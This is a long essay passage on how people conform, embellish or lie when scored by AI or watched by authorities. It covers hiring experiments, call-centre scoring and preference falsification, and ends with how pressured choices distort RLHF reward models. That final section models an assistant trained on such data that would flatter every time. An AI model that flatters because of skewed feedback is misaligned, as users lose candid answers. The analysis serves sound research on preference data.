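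Silence is also hard to measure because it seldom leaves a record. Steinhardt and Göbel found that systematic deletion after posting did not explain the missing criticism on Weibo, although some critical posts seem to have disappeared once they gained attention. Users might have agreed with the government, known too little to object, or decided not to post their criticism. All three would leave the same gap in the data. Searches are easier to study because researchers can compare their number before and after an event. Marthews and Tucker did this with Google searches in 41 countries and found fewer searches for sensitive terms after the Snowden leaks.

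## What people do when they know an AI is judging them

Participants in most surveillance studies had nobody to impress. A newer group of experiments comes closer to the situation of a job applicant, who does. Researchers give everyone the same task but tell some people that an AI will judge the result and others that a person will. Any difference in how the two groups behave is then caused by what they believe about the judge. The comparison can't measure the effect of being judged itself, because both groups expect a judge. Only one of the experiments below also included people who didn't expect to be judged.

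### The AI assessment effect

Ana called herself methodical in her video interview because she thought the software would favor it. Many people seem to reason the same way. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to judge them. The paper calls this the AI assessment effect.

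Researchers first tested whether people present themselves as more analytical to an AI on Upwork, a site where companies hire freelancers. They posted two advertisements for someone to plan a real event, identical except that one promised assessment by an AI and the other by a human recruiter, and invited 1,861 freelancers to apply to one or the other. Applicants had to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical) in a way that would convince the assessor. In the 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the recruiter. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Upwork did not let the researchers assign people strictly at random.

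Study 1 fixed the second problem. In it, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. They were not told what the task was, so nothing about it could favor one approach. Those who expected an AI to assess them agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less with statements about going by feeling (4.20 versus 4.82). Study 2 found a similar gap among 1,166 Americans from a sample that matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Knowing more about AI, liking it or using it often did not significantly change the effect. Younger people reacted more, and there was no clear effect beyond about age 62.

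In Study 3, Goergen and colleagues added a group who described how they approach tasks, with no mention of assessment. This group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human judge and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting either judge made people sound more analytical, but the effect was more than twice as large with the AI.

At least four days later, the participants answered again, many of them for the other kind of judge. If an employer hired only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

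No employer used the cutoff of 6, so this figure is only an illustration. People who faced both judges averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human, so a small change in score moves many of them across that cutoff. Some would have crossed it by chance, because few people answer the same questions identically several days apart, but other cutoffs gave similar patterns. A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is large enough to change who gets hired, though skeptics can fairly call it a small effect.

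All these numbers are self-reports of how people would approach a task, and nobody checked them against behavior. Studies 4 to 6 replaced the rating scale with a choice that had consequences. In Study 4, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They knew that either an algorithm or a person would use the ranking to decide whether to admit them to an exclusive research pool.

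The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they fill the top four places, 26 if they fill the bottom four, and 18 if analytical and intuitive attributes are evenly mixed. The median was 18 for people with a human judge and 16 for people with an algorithmic judge. A person could produce that difference by moving one analytical attribute above two intuitive ones. The rankings are better evidence than the rating scales because something depended on them, but they are still self-descriptions and don't show that anyone thought more analytically.

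The effect is clearly conformity, since people changed their behavior to match what they believed the assessor expected. It counts as gaming only if the software gives points for sounding analytical, and the participants had no way of knowing whether it did.

### The belief behind the effect

In Study 1, participants also rated how much the assessor would emphasize analytical attributes over intuitive ones. They gave the AI an average of 5.79 out of 7 and the human 4.19. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical answers. This analysis can't prove that the belief causes the behavior, so Goergen and colleagues tried changing the belief.

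In Study 5a, one group had to write down reasons their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. In Study 5b, one group read that people are wrong to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, then wrote down why this algorithm might be able to focus on them. In Study 6, one group read, in wording copied from some real employers, that an AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision. Each study had more than 2,300 participants, who all did the ranking task. The table gives the median total for the analytical attributes, where a lower number means a more analytical self-description.

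| Study | Human judge | AI judge | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI judge, after doubting their own expectations) |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI judge, after thinking about its intuitive side) |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, human final decision) |

Making people doubt their belief removed the effect. Making them think about the algorithm's capacity for intuition reversed it: they presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human judge did. The instruction in Study 5b was heavy-handed, and participants may have taken it as a hint about which answers would succeed. If they did, they were still shaping their answers to suit the judge they imagined.

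Having a human make the final decision removed only about half of the effect, based on the medians. A likely reason is that applicants still have to get past the AI before a person sees them.

### Captions written for ChatGPT

In an experiment by Almog and colleagues, participants wrote image captions for pay, so the researchers could measure behavior without asking people to describe themselves. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and participants earned a dollar for each one that ranked in the top 30% for its image. Everyone knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. The only difference between the groups was that one expected ChatGPT to grade the captions and the other expected a human graduate.

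People writing for ChatGPT produced captions averaging 251 characters, compared with 229 for the other group, and took an average of 85 seconds per caption, compared with 94. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, nearly twice the other group's 10.4%. Pasting explains the time they saved, because the two groups did not differ in speed after controlling for it. Their typed captions were also longer, so pasting does not explain the extra length.

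Pasting is an imperfect sign of outside help, since people can paste their own notes or retype what a chatbot wrote. When the researchers asked directly, 13 of the 208 participants said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would.

Whether the captions got worse depends on who graded them and whether the scores were adjusted for length. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 out of 9 to captions by people who expected it to grade them, and 6.32 to captions by people who expected a human. Human graders slightly preferred the captions by people who expected ChatGPT, giving them 5.07 on average and the others 4.97, because they liked pasted captions and that group had more of them. After the researchers adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the human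 graders preferred the captions written for a human, by about an eighth to a fifth of a standard deviation.

Adjusting for caption length needs care because the choice of grader also affected length. Long captions were more common when ChatGPT was the grader, so a person who writes 250 characters for a human may be more diligent than one who writes 250 for ChatGPT. An employer who shared the human graders' tastes and ignored length would have had little reason to be dissatisfied.

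Participants with a human grader also said that a high score made them happier, regardless of what it paid (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). Almog and colleagues think this could explain why they took more care. The results mostly count against the improvement view, at least where an AI replaces a human grader, because people delivered more text in less time, with more outside help and no clear gain in quality. The results fit the gaming view better, though using a chatbot to write a caption isn't gaming if the client only wants a good caption. People also showed no sign of falling silent, but they had no reason to in a task that paid for text.

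### Lying to a machine

The caption experiment's rules didn't forbid pasting, whereas *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) studied plain lying. Participants from two Zurich universities tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs for each toss they reported as a success, and nobody could check their reports. Each participant reported the results to an experimenter by voice call or text chat, through an online form, or to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

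Honest reports would average 50% successes, so the researchers could estimate how many failures people had turned into successes:

cheating rate = (reported success rate − 50%) / 50%

People on the voice call reported about 54% successes, which implies a cheating rate of 7.6%. The rate was about three times as high with the online form, at 23.4%. By the same formula, it was about 12% for the text chat and 20% for the automated voice. Whether a person received the report therefore mattered more than whether people talked or typed, and a human-sounding recording did not have the same effect as a person.

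People who reported to a machine were almost three times as likely as those who reported to a person to claim eight or more successes, a number that would look suspicious. Claims of six or seven were about equally common in both groups. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people care what another person will think of them, even a stranger who cannot punish them. In a second experiment, participants reported a first round of tosses and could then choose between the call and the form. For each extra success they had reported, they were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form.

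The machines in the first experiment, which dates from 2013 and 2014, only received reports and did not judge anyone. A scoring system may also catch a lie, and people who think machines are accurate might lie to them less.

Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added the risk of being checked and penalized. They had 170 students draw a numbered card in private and report the number, knowing that one winner per session would receive €15 times the number they reported. Nearly every card was a 2. A higher report was more likely to trigger a check, and a bigger lie was more likely to bring a penalty. A winner who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of ending up with €15 and a 60% chance of keeping €90. That lie was worth €60 on average, twice the €30 for telling the truth.

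When students knew these rules, whether a person or a machine checked them made no significant difference. About half lied in either case, and most of them lied by less than they could have. Other students knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check them and whether to reduce their payment. Among these students, 18 of the 22 who lied to the machine claimed a 6, compared with 9 of the 17 who lied to the person. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The lies differed in size, but the samples are small enough that a few students could have changed that result.

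The two experiments support the gaming view with a qualification. A machine can remove the embarrassment of lying to a person, but when people knew how a machine would check them, they lied to it about as much as to a person. The simple models of gaming leave out this embarrassment.

### Interviews with no one on the other side

In a one-way video interview, applicants record answers to set questions, and a recruiter or a program evaluates the recording later. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, examines how the choice of evaluator changes applicants' answers. The university publicized the paper in September 2026.

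In the first experiment in the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, 466 people recorded interviews for an invented management job. One group expected a human evaluator and another expected an AI. A third group expected an AI and also read that it would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of what people said and specific keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

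Afterward, participants said how much they agreed with statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials." On a seven-point scale, those who faced the unexplained AI scored 0.45 points higher for making things up than those who expected a human. They also did less self-promotion of the honest kind, such as describing relevant experience they really had, and felt more stressed. The group that read the explanation did not differ significantly from the group with a human evaluator on any of these three measures. Tripling the bonus for a good interview, from $4 to $12, did not change the pattern.

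Lakhiwal and colleagues then repeated the test with a real job. They paid people $3 for a short piece of writing and invited them to apply by video for a second job, which paid $50 for two hours and had 100 places. 398 people applied. Applicants again admitted to more invention when the evaluator was an unexplained AI than when it was a human, by 0.42 points, and explaining the AI removed most of the difference. Explaining a human evaluator's criteria had no significant effect.

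Most people in this second experiment said they had invented almost nothing. The average answer on the invention scale was 1.5, where 1 is the lowest possible. The university's account, in which Lakhiwal describes applicants as "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation", makes the problem sound bigger than it was.

Applicants may have understated their own lies, so the researchers also had 398 outside raters each read one applicant's writing sample and then watch that applicant's interview. The raters saw about 0.6 points more embellishment when the applicant had faced an unexplained AI, and they thought these applicants performed worse. With an explained AI, the gap in embellishment shrank to 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the raters and applicants agreed, the result is unlikely to come only from how willing people were to confess.

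Not every study finds that AI makes applicants less honest. Suen and Hung, in *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025), studied 144 pairs of applicants and interviewers and found less outright invention when AI helped with the assessment. A human interviewer still took part, which may have kept applicants more careful. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, a field study of real job applicants, found that the design of the interview software could raise or lower both honest and deceptive self-presentation. The increase in lying found in other studies therefore seems to occur mainly when applicants face a program alone and know nothing about how it works.

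### CVs that match the advertisement

The ChatGPT CVs in Privacy International's test named no employers or universities but still did very well, so they are an example of successful gaming. For the test, the group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted vacancies for a legal officer and a technologist, using descriptions from its own earlier job advertisements (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

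The ChatGPT version repeated the vocabulary of the advertisement, and a person who copied the same phrases by hand might have done as well, so the test doesn't show that software prefers AI writing as such. The test also included no real applicants, so it measures the reward for gaming the software but not how many people try to get it.

Human readers may react in the opposite way. Almog and colleagues cite research by Awuah and colleagues in which people evaluating applications to a nonprofit marked down cover letters that looked ChatGPT-assisted. So someone who writes one CV for software and another for a person may be responding sensibly to a real difference in how the two judge applications.

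In its reply to Privacy International, Talenteria (2026) described its product as a tool that supports recruiters and does not replace them. A recruiter reading the CV could notice that it names no employers, but she might not overrule the score. In a further experiment, Lakhiwal and colleagues had 932 people evaluate the recorded interviews and showed half of these evaluators an AI score. Those who saw the score relied on it and discounted their own judgment, even though the score did not separate honest applicants from dishonest ones.

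### Real criteria and imagined ones

Copying a job advertisement's vocabulary raised a score that some employers use. People based most of their other changes in these experiments on guesses about the criteria, and some of those guesses were wrong.

For example, the caption writers who expected a human grader wrote less, and Almog and colleagues suggest that they thought a human would like concise writing. An extra 100 characters actually raised the human graders' marks by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point, so writing less was a worse strategy with a human than with ChatGPT.

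Job applicants can misjudge the criteria even more badly. Goergen and colleagues found that people emphasize logic and play down feeling when an AI assesses them. But the vendor whose software scored the interviews in Lakhiwal's first experiment advertises a measure of "affinity", defined by traits such as politeness, compassion and cooperation. The software computes it from facial expressions, such as movements of the cheeks and eyebrows. An applicant who tried to look rational and unemotional for this software could have lowered her score.

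The affinity scores also show that people can gain from a change they did not plan. Applicants who faced the unexplained AI averaged 61.4 out of 100, while those who expected a human averaged 56.8. Those facing the AI had lied more and felt worse, and their faces showed a stronger mixture of happiness and sadness. Perhaps nervous smiling raised their scores. Applicants who had read that facial expressions affected the score also averaged 56.8, so knowing this gave them no visible advantage, though a determined applicant with time to practice might do better.

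Real applicants have to guess because employers tell them so little. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reviewed the privacy notices of employers that automate recruitment. Its *Key findings* says that candidates would know such tools were in use, but that many employers gave only general information about them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. Equalture had not told them who or what would assess them, but most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly said they had adjusted their behavior more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion explains very little of the variation in how much people said they adjusted.

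Seeing one's own score could correct a bad guess, but it can also mislead. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) showed people algorithmic scores that were completely wrong, and their behavior moved toward what the scores had predicted. This supports the conformity view, though the participants were conforming to a description of themselves. The evidence on feedback gives less support to the improvement view. In *Asynchronous Video Interviews and Artificial Intelligence*, Skousen, Steffen and colleagues (2022) tested AI feedback on a large interview platform and did not find that it improved people's performance.

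### Call centers

Call-center workers receive scores continually, so they have more chances than job applicants to learn what raises those scores. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-center workers and interviews with union representatives at eight centers. It found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance have their calls recorded constantly, usually for software that analyzes sentiment. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can score all of them. The union representatives said the results can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

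Even with this much feedback, agents can find the criteria hard to work out. Some have seen their scores fall without explanation since the software arrived. Developers and managers tell them that the software analyzes only the technical content of a call, but many agents suspect that it also responds to tone or accent. An agent who believes this has a reason to flatten her accent, whether or not it affects her score. Many managers don't understand the scoring well enough to say whether it does.

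The agents were constantly observed, under unclear rules, by an employer with power over their pay. The first view expects people in these conditions to become cautious and alike. Pannini and Benassi reported stress and distrust, but did not measure whether agents spoke differently to customers. Agents felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it, so their worry was partly about having no way to appeal.

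Some of what looks like a reaction to AI may be a reaction to the employer. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-center workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. The workers mostly traced their concerns about new technology to company culture, business models and their relationships with managers. A laboratory experiment deliberately removes these influences, which makes its result easier to interpret but harder to apply to a workplace where people already distrust management.

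The better evidence on job behavior comes from ride-hailing, where drivers' choices affect what they actually earn. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a study by Liu and colleagues that compared Uber drivers with conventional taxi drivers. Uber tracks its drivers' routes much more closely, yet when surge pricing raised fares, its drivers were more likely to take detours that earned them money at the passenger's expense.

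## Whether outward conformity becomes real belief or habit

Suppose Ana, who called herself methodical to suit the interview software, gets the job. The company keeps scoring her, and five years later she still calls herself methodical. She may still be acting, in which case records of what she says are inaccurate about her values. If she has come to believe it, the records are accurate but her values have changed. She might also have got into the habit of planning every task step by step, without deciding that this is the better way to work.

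A developer who trains an AI on such records could in principle correct for pretense by finding out what people say in private. That would not help once people sincerely hold the views they used to fake, because their private and public answers would match.

### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of this kind of acting. In a passage from *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express without social pressure, from her public preference, which she conveys to others. In preference falsification, the two differ. If social pressure actually persuades her, they match again and the term no longer applies.

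In Kuran's theory, a person weighs three payoffs when she decides what to say. Intrinsic utility is what she gains or loses from the decision the group finally makes. Reputational utility comes from how other people reward or punish her for what she said. Expressive utility comes from speaking her mind, or "displaying personal integrity", as Kuran puts it in a passage quoted by the newsletter post *Quick Take*. Put simply:

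payoff from a statement = intrinsic utility + reputational utility + expressive utility

Suppose an employee dislikes a new pay policy, and her employer monitors the staff chat. One comment is unlikely to change the policy, so what she writes has little effect on what she gets from it. Say that honesty is worth 5 points to her. She would lose 8 points in reputation if she were the only critic, and 1 point less for each colleague who has already criticized the policy. If nobody else has, she praises it. Once four colleagues have, she would lose only 4 points, so she says what she thinks.

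### How one person can change what everyone says

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. If ten employees all dislike a policy and have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first speaks out without waiting for anyone. The second then follows her, the third follows those two, and so on until all ten have spoken.

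If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first employee would still speak, but nobody would join in because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of critics would fall from ten to one.

Granovetter writes the rule as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the group who have spoken by time *t*, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. In the first group, 20% have a threshold of 10% or lower, so once 10% have spoken, the share who have spoken rises to 20%, then 30%, and so on. In the second group, only 10% have a threshold that low, so the share stays at 10%.

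Granovetter's own example is a crowd of 100 people who may or may not riot. He warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Someone who read the two staff chats would probably conclude that the first office hated the policy and the second mostly accepted it. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) similarly explains why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that seemed secure.

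Scoring could remove the safety in numbers that these models rely on. If software deducts five points for every critical message, no matter how many people send one, nobody gains by waiting for others. There is still some safety in numbers if the company ranks its employees against one another, because when all ten criticize the policy, they all lose the same points and nobody drops in the ranking. A fixed penalty might therefore keep people quiet more reliably than a ranking.

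Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. His model shows how hidden opinions can surface or stay hidden, but not whether people still hold them after years of hiding them.

### Hidden support for working women in Saudi Arabia

Some opinions do last. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Saudi husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work, and in a 2018 national survey of young married men, only 4% had a wife working outside the home.

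Each man attended a session with 29 others from his area, about half of whom he knew. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded the men for correctly guessing how the others in the room had answered, and about three-quarters underestimated how many had agreed. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

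Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the men the true number. At the end of the session, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men who had heard the number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more wives in the informed group found work.

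The effect of the information was just as large among men who had already supported women's work. These men seem to have acted differently because they now expected less disapproval from their neighbors, though the information might also have won over some opponents.

The men could have been giving the answer they thought a foreign university wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men nationally using a method that hides each person's answer. They found 80% support, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. A 2010–2011 poll had already found 79% support among Saudi men in the same age group. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students in Riyadh that largely replicated the underestimation. However, the survey found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's jobs affect family life, so the result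 may not hold for every opinion about working women.

The pressure on these men came from people they knew, not from software that scored them. In another survey, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who discussed it least misjudged other men's opinions the most. An AI trained on what such men said in public would have been unlikely to learn what they thought.

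### Secret answers in Russia and China

The method that hid the Saudi men's answers is called a list experiment, and political scientists often use it in autocracies. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015. Some respondents saw a list of three politicians, and others saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. They all said how many they supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.11 without Putin on the list and 1.92 with him, and the difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did, so there was little sign that people were faking.

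In June 2021, the gap was much wider. About 69% of respondents supported Putin when asked directly, but the list experiments put his support at 46% to 48%. Frye and colleagues also tested Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, and his support fell from 61% to 39%. That drop is almost exactly as large as Putin's, though Russians have no obvious reason to fake support for Brezhnev. The gap therefore seems to come at least partly from people undercounting when a list is longer, rather than from fear. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some faking.

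Estimates for China also range widely, with earlier list experiments cited in *Making the List* finding that people overstated their trust in the government by 4 to 28 percentage points. Without a test like the one for Brezhnev, it is hard to know how much of a large gap comes from fear. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, suggest instead using the pattern of a person's answers across many questions to separate sincere supporters from people who fake support and people who openly withhold it.

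The Russian results are therefore weak evidence of a large hidden opposition. But conformity can also produce sincere support if people come to like a leader because everyone else seems to.

### When acting persuades other people

In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about Putin's popularity changes support for him, using four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. Some respondents read his approval figure with a comment that a strong and stable majority supported him. Others read the same figure with a comment that it was lower than in recent years. The second version reduced support for Putin by 6 to 11 percentage points compared with a group that read neither. The first had no significant effect, perhaps because respondents already believed it.

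Respondents who read that Putin's ratings had fallen may simply have felt freer to admit that they disliked him. To test this, Buckley and colleagues added a list experiment to one survey, with more than 14,000 respondents. Support fell by 12 points in the list experiment too, even though nobody had to reveal an opinion of Putin. Undercounting is unlikely to explain the drop because it should affect every group equally. Some people seem to have changed their minds, but the surveys measured this only minutes after they read the text and can't show how long the change lasted.

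If people sincerely adopt what they take to be the majority view, they can come to believe opinions that others only pretend to hold. Suppose ten employees praise the pay policy in the company chat to protect their scores. A new colleague reads the chat and concludes that the policy is fair. She is sincere when she says so, and an anonymous survey would not reveal a hidden objection from her.

Kuran argues, according to Living Economics' summary *Private Truths and Public Lies*, that private opinion eventually moves against ideas the public disfavors, because people who never hear an idea may never think of it. The Saudi men are a partial counterexample, since most of them supported women working even though they rarely discussed it.

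People can also persuade themselves by making a choice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that after people choose between two options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Ana may well come to believe that she is methodical if she had never thought much about it, but she is less likely to turn against the strikers just because she deleted a post supporting them.

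The evidence on habits is mixed. The insured drivers became less careful once the monitoring device was gone, but people who changed their behavior to train an AI kept behaving that way afterward.

### East Germany after the Stasi

Stronger evidence of lasting change comes from East Germany. In the 1980s, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers, citizens who secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Their reports could hurt people's prospects much as a bad score can. Universities turned away people suspected of opposing the regime, and employers passed them over for promotion.

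Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied whether people from counties with more informers still differed from others after the regime fell. They could not just compare all counties, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. But each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, while the central government decided almost all other policy, so the number of informers often changed at a district border when little else did.

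Lichter and colleagues compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of these borders. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting informers, they predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They also found no significant link between the later number of informers and differences in voter turnout or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s.

They then used a long-running household survey to follow people according to where they had lived in 1989. The average county had about 38 active informers per 10,000 residents. About 14 more per 10,000 lowered people's trust in strangers, measured in 2003 and 2008, by 0.1 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The same increase also reduced the share who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points and monthly income by €84. Trust and political engagement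 fell before incomes did, so lower incomes are unlikely to be the main cause. The 2021 journal version by Lichter and colleagues also reports persistently lower trust.

People who had lived among more informers were thus still warier more than a decade after the Stasi had closed. These results don't show that they also became more committed socialists, as the regime wanted. A person can become truly wary without coming to share the regime's beliefs, and her guarded answers may then accurately reflect her distrust while revealing little about her politics.

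Stasi surveillance is only partly comparable to scoring. Stasi informers betrayed people who knew them, which gave East Germans a reason to distrust both friends and strangers. Being scored by a credit formula doesn't give people that reason. The study also compares heavier with lighter surveillance, so it doesn't measure how living under surveillance differs from living without it.

The experiments on AI assessment cannot show whether scoring has lasting effects of this kind, because Goergen, Almog, Lakhiwal and their colleagues tested how people behaved on one or two occasions, and none tracked people's beliefs over years of scoring. Predictions that AI scoring will change people's values in the long run therefore depend on evidence about other kinds of pressure.

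### When an adapted preference is a person's own

If scoring does change what people want, it is unclear whether their new preferences should count as their own. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) illustrates this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor for a long time learn to want little, so a survey of their satisfaction would understate how badly off they are.

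One answer is to give such preferences less weight. Suppose Ana has lost interest in politics after years of avoiding it online. If her interest would return within a year of the scoring ending, her indifference is a poor guide to what she values. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value when inequality has shaped them.

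The opposing view is that everyone forms preferences under pressure from parents, schools and employers, so if pressure disqualified a preference, few would be left. Someone would also have to decide which of Ana's preferences were really hers, and she could reasonably object to a government or an AI company doing so. Shaping people's preferences is also not always bad, and Kanwal and Tran give moral education and anti-smoking campaigns as examples. On this view, Ana's lack of interest in politics is her own if she now stands by it, whatever caused it.

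Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems change what people want over time, whether or not their designers intend it, so an AI that satisfies people's current preferences can still do harm. For example, YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and the site can then satisfy the obsession it helped create. Kanwal and Tran would allow such influence only if a person's values stay coherent and rest on sound information, she is safe from manipulation and keeps her power to act, and she endorses the change when she reflects on it. The proposal is theoretical, and much depends on how anyone would measure these conditions.

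The last condition is the easiest to apply to Ana. Suppose she learns that the software never rewarded methodical people and scored her facial expressions instead. By this test, her preference for planning her work step by step is her own if she continues because it improves her analyses, but probably never was if she feels foolish and stops.

Reflection is a weaker test for someone who has lived with scores since childhood. She may endorse the values her school, bank and employer rewarded, but she would be judging them by standards the scores helped form. Researchers could instead remove one source of pressure for a random half of a group and see whether that half's choices change, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh. That worked because the men still held the view they were hiding. If they had given it up, telling them about their neighbors' opinions might have changed their minds,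 but it could not have shown what they would have thought without the pressure.

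## How altered behavior misleads a system that learns from it

Suppose Ana's company trains an AI assistant on its employees' choices. Ana and her colleagues are asked to choose between two answers about whether the new pay policy is fair. One is candid about who loses money, and the other praises the policy. The employees know the company scores them on their picks. The developer wants to learn which answer they think is better, but sees only which one they pick.

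### Value plus pressure

In the usual formula for fitting a reward model, choices depend only on how much better people think one answer is than the other. Being scored adds a second term:

P(candid answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + s))

Here *v* is how much more people privately value the candid answer. The pressure *s* is negative if choosing that answer could hurt their scores. The standard model has no *s*, so a developer who fits it to scored choices gets *v* + *s* and mistakes it for *v*.

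Suppose *v* is 0.5. Without pressure, 62% of employees would choose the candid answer. A pressure of −1 lowers the sum to −0.5, so only 38% would choose the candid answer. The reward model then wrongly ranks the flattering answer higher.

Collecting more choices of the same kind makes this worse. The margin of error on the developer's estimate of 38% shrinks from about 10 percentage points with 100 choices to about one point with 10,000, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong ranking. Testing the reward model on choices it wasn't trained on doesn't help if the same pressure shaped those choices.

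Random mistakes do less harm than pressure. If employees felt no pressure but reversed 30% of their choices by accident, about 55% of the choices would still favor the candid answer. Random mistakes can't reverse a ranking unless they affect more than half of the choices, but pressure can, especially when the choice is close. If *v* were 3 instead of 0.5, a pressure of −1 would lower the candid answer's share only from 95% to 88%.

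Pressures that differ from person to person can also partly cancel out. If half the employees feel a pressure of −1 and the other half a pressure of +1, about 60% choose the candid answer, close to the true 62%. But if half feel −1 and the rest feel none, the two answers tie. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) similarly suggest that stressful working conditions could shift the judgments of many paid workers who compare AI answers in the same direction. These comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training. Checking whether the workers agree with one another would not reveal a shift they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and do not show that it happens.

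Post-training can then exaggerate the error. In the example, people still chose the candid answer 38% of the time, but an assistant that always gave the higher-rated answer would flatter every time.

### Comparing scored and unscored choices

The developer can estimate the pressure by letting a random half of the employees choose without being scored. The logarithm of the odds turns each group's percentage back into a sum of value and pressure:

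unscored: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.5 = v

scored: ln(0.38 / 0.62) = −0.5 = v + s

Subtracting the first line from the second gives s = −1.

Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups have similar private values, but the calculation also requires the unscored employees to believe that nobody is scoring them. If they still feel half the pressure, they split 50–50, and the developer concludes that the pressure is only −0.5 and that the employees privately have no preference.

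Both groups must also choose with equal care. Suppose being scored makes people concentrate, so their private preference counts twice as much. The scored group's sum is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the developer again underestimates the pressure by half.

The method also misses sincere converts, who answer the same way whether or not anyone scores them.

Finally, the estimate covers only one pair of answers. The developer can infer little about the pressure to praise a recipe from the pressure to praise a pay policy, so they have to test many kinds of question or assume some pattern across them.

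### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also change their behavior because they know an AI will learn from it, even if nobody scores them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer.

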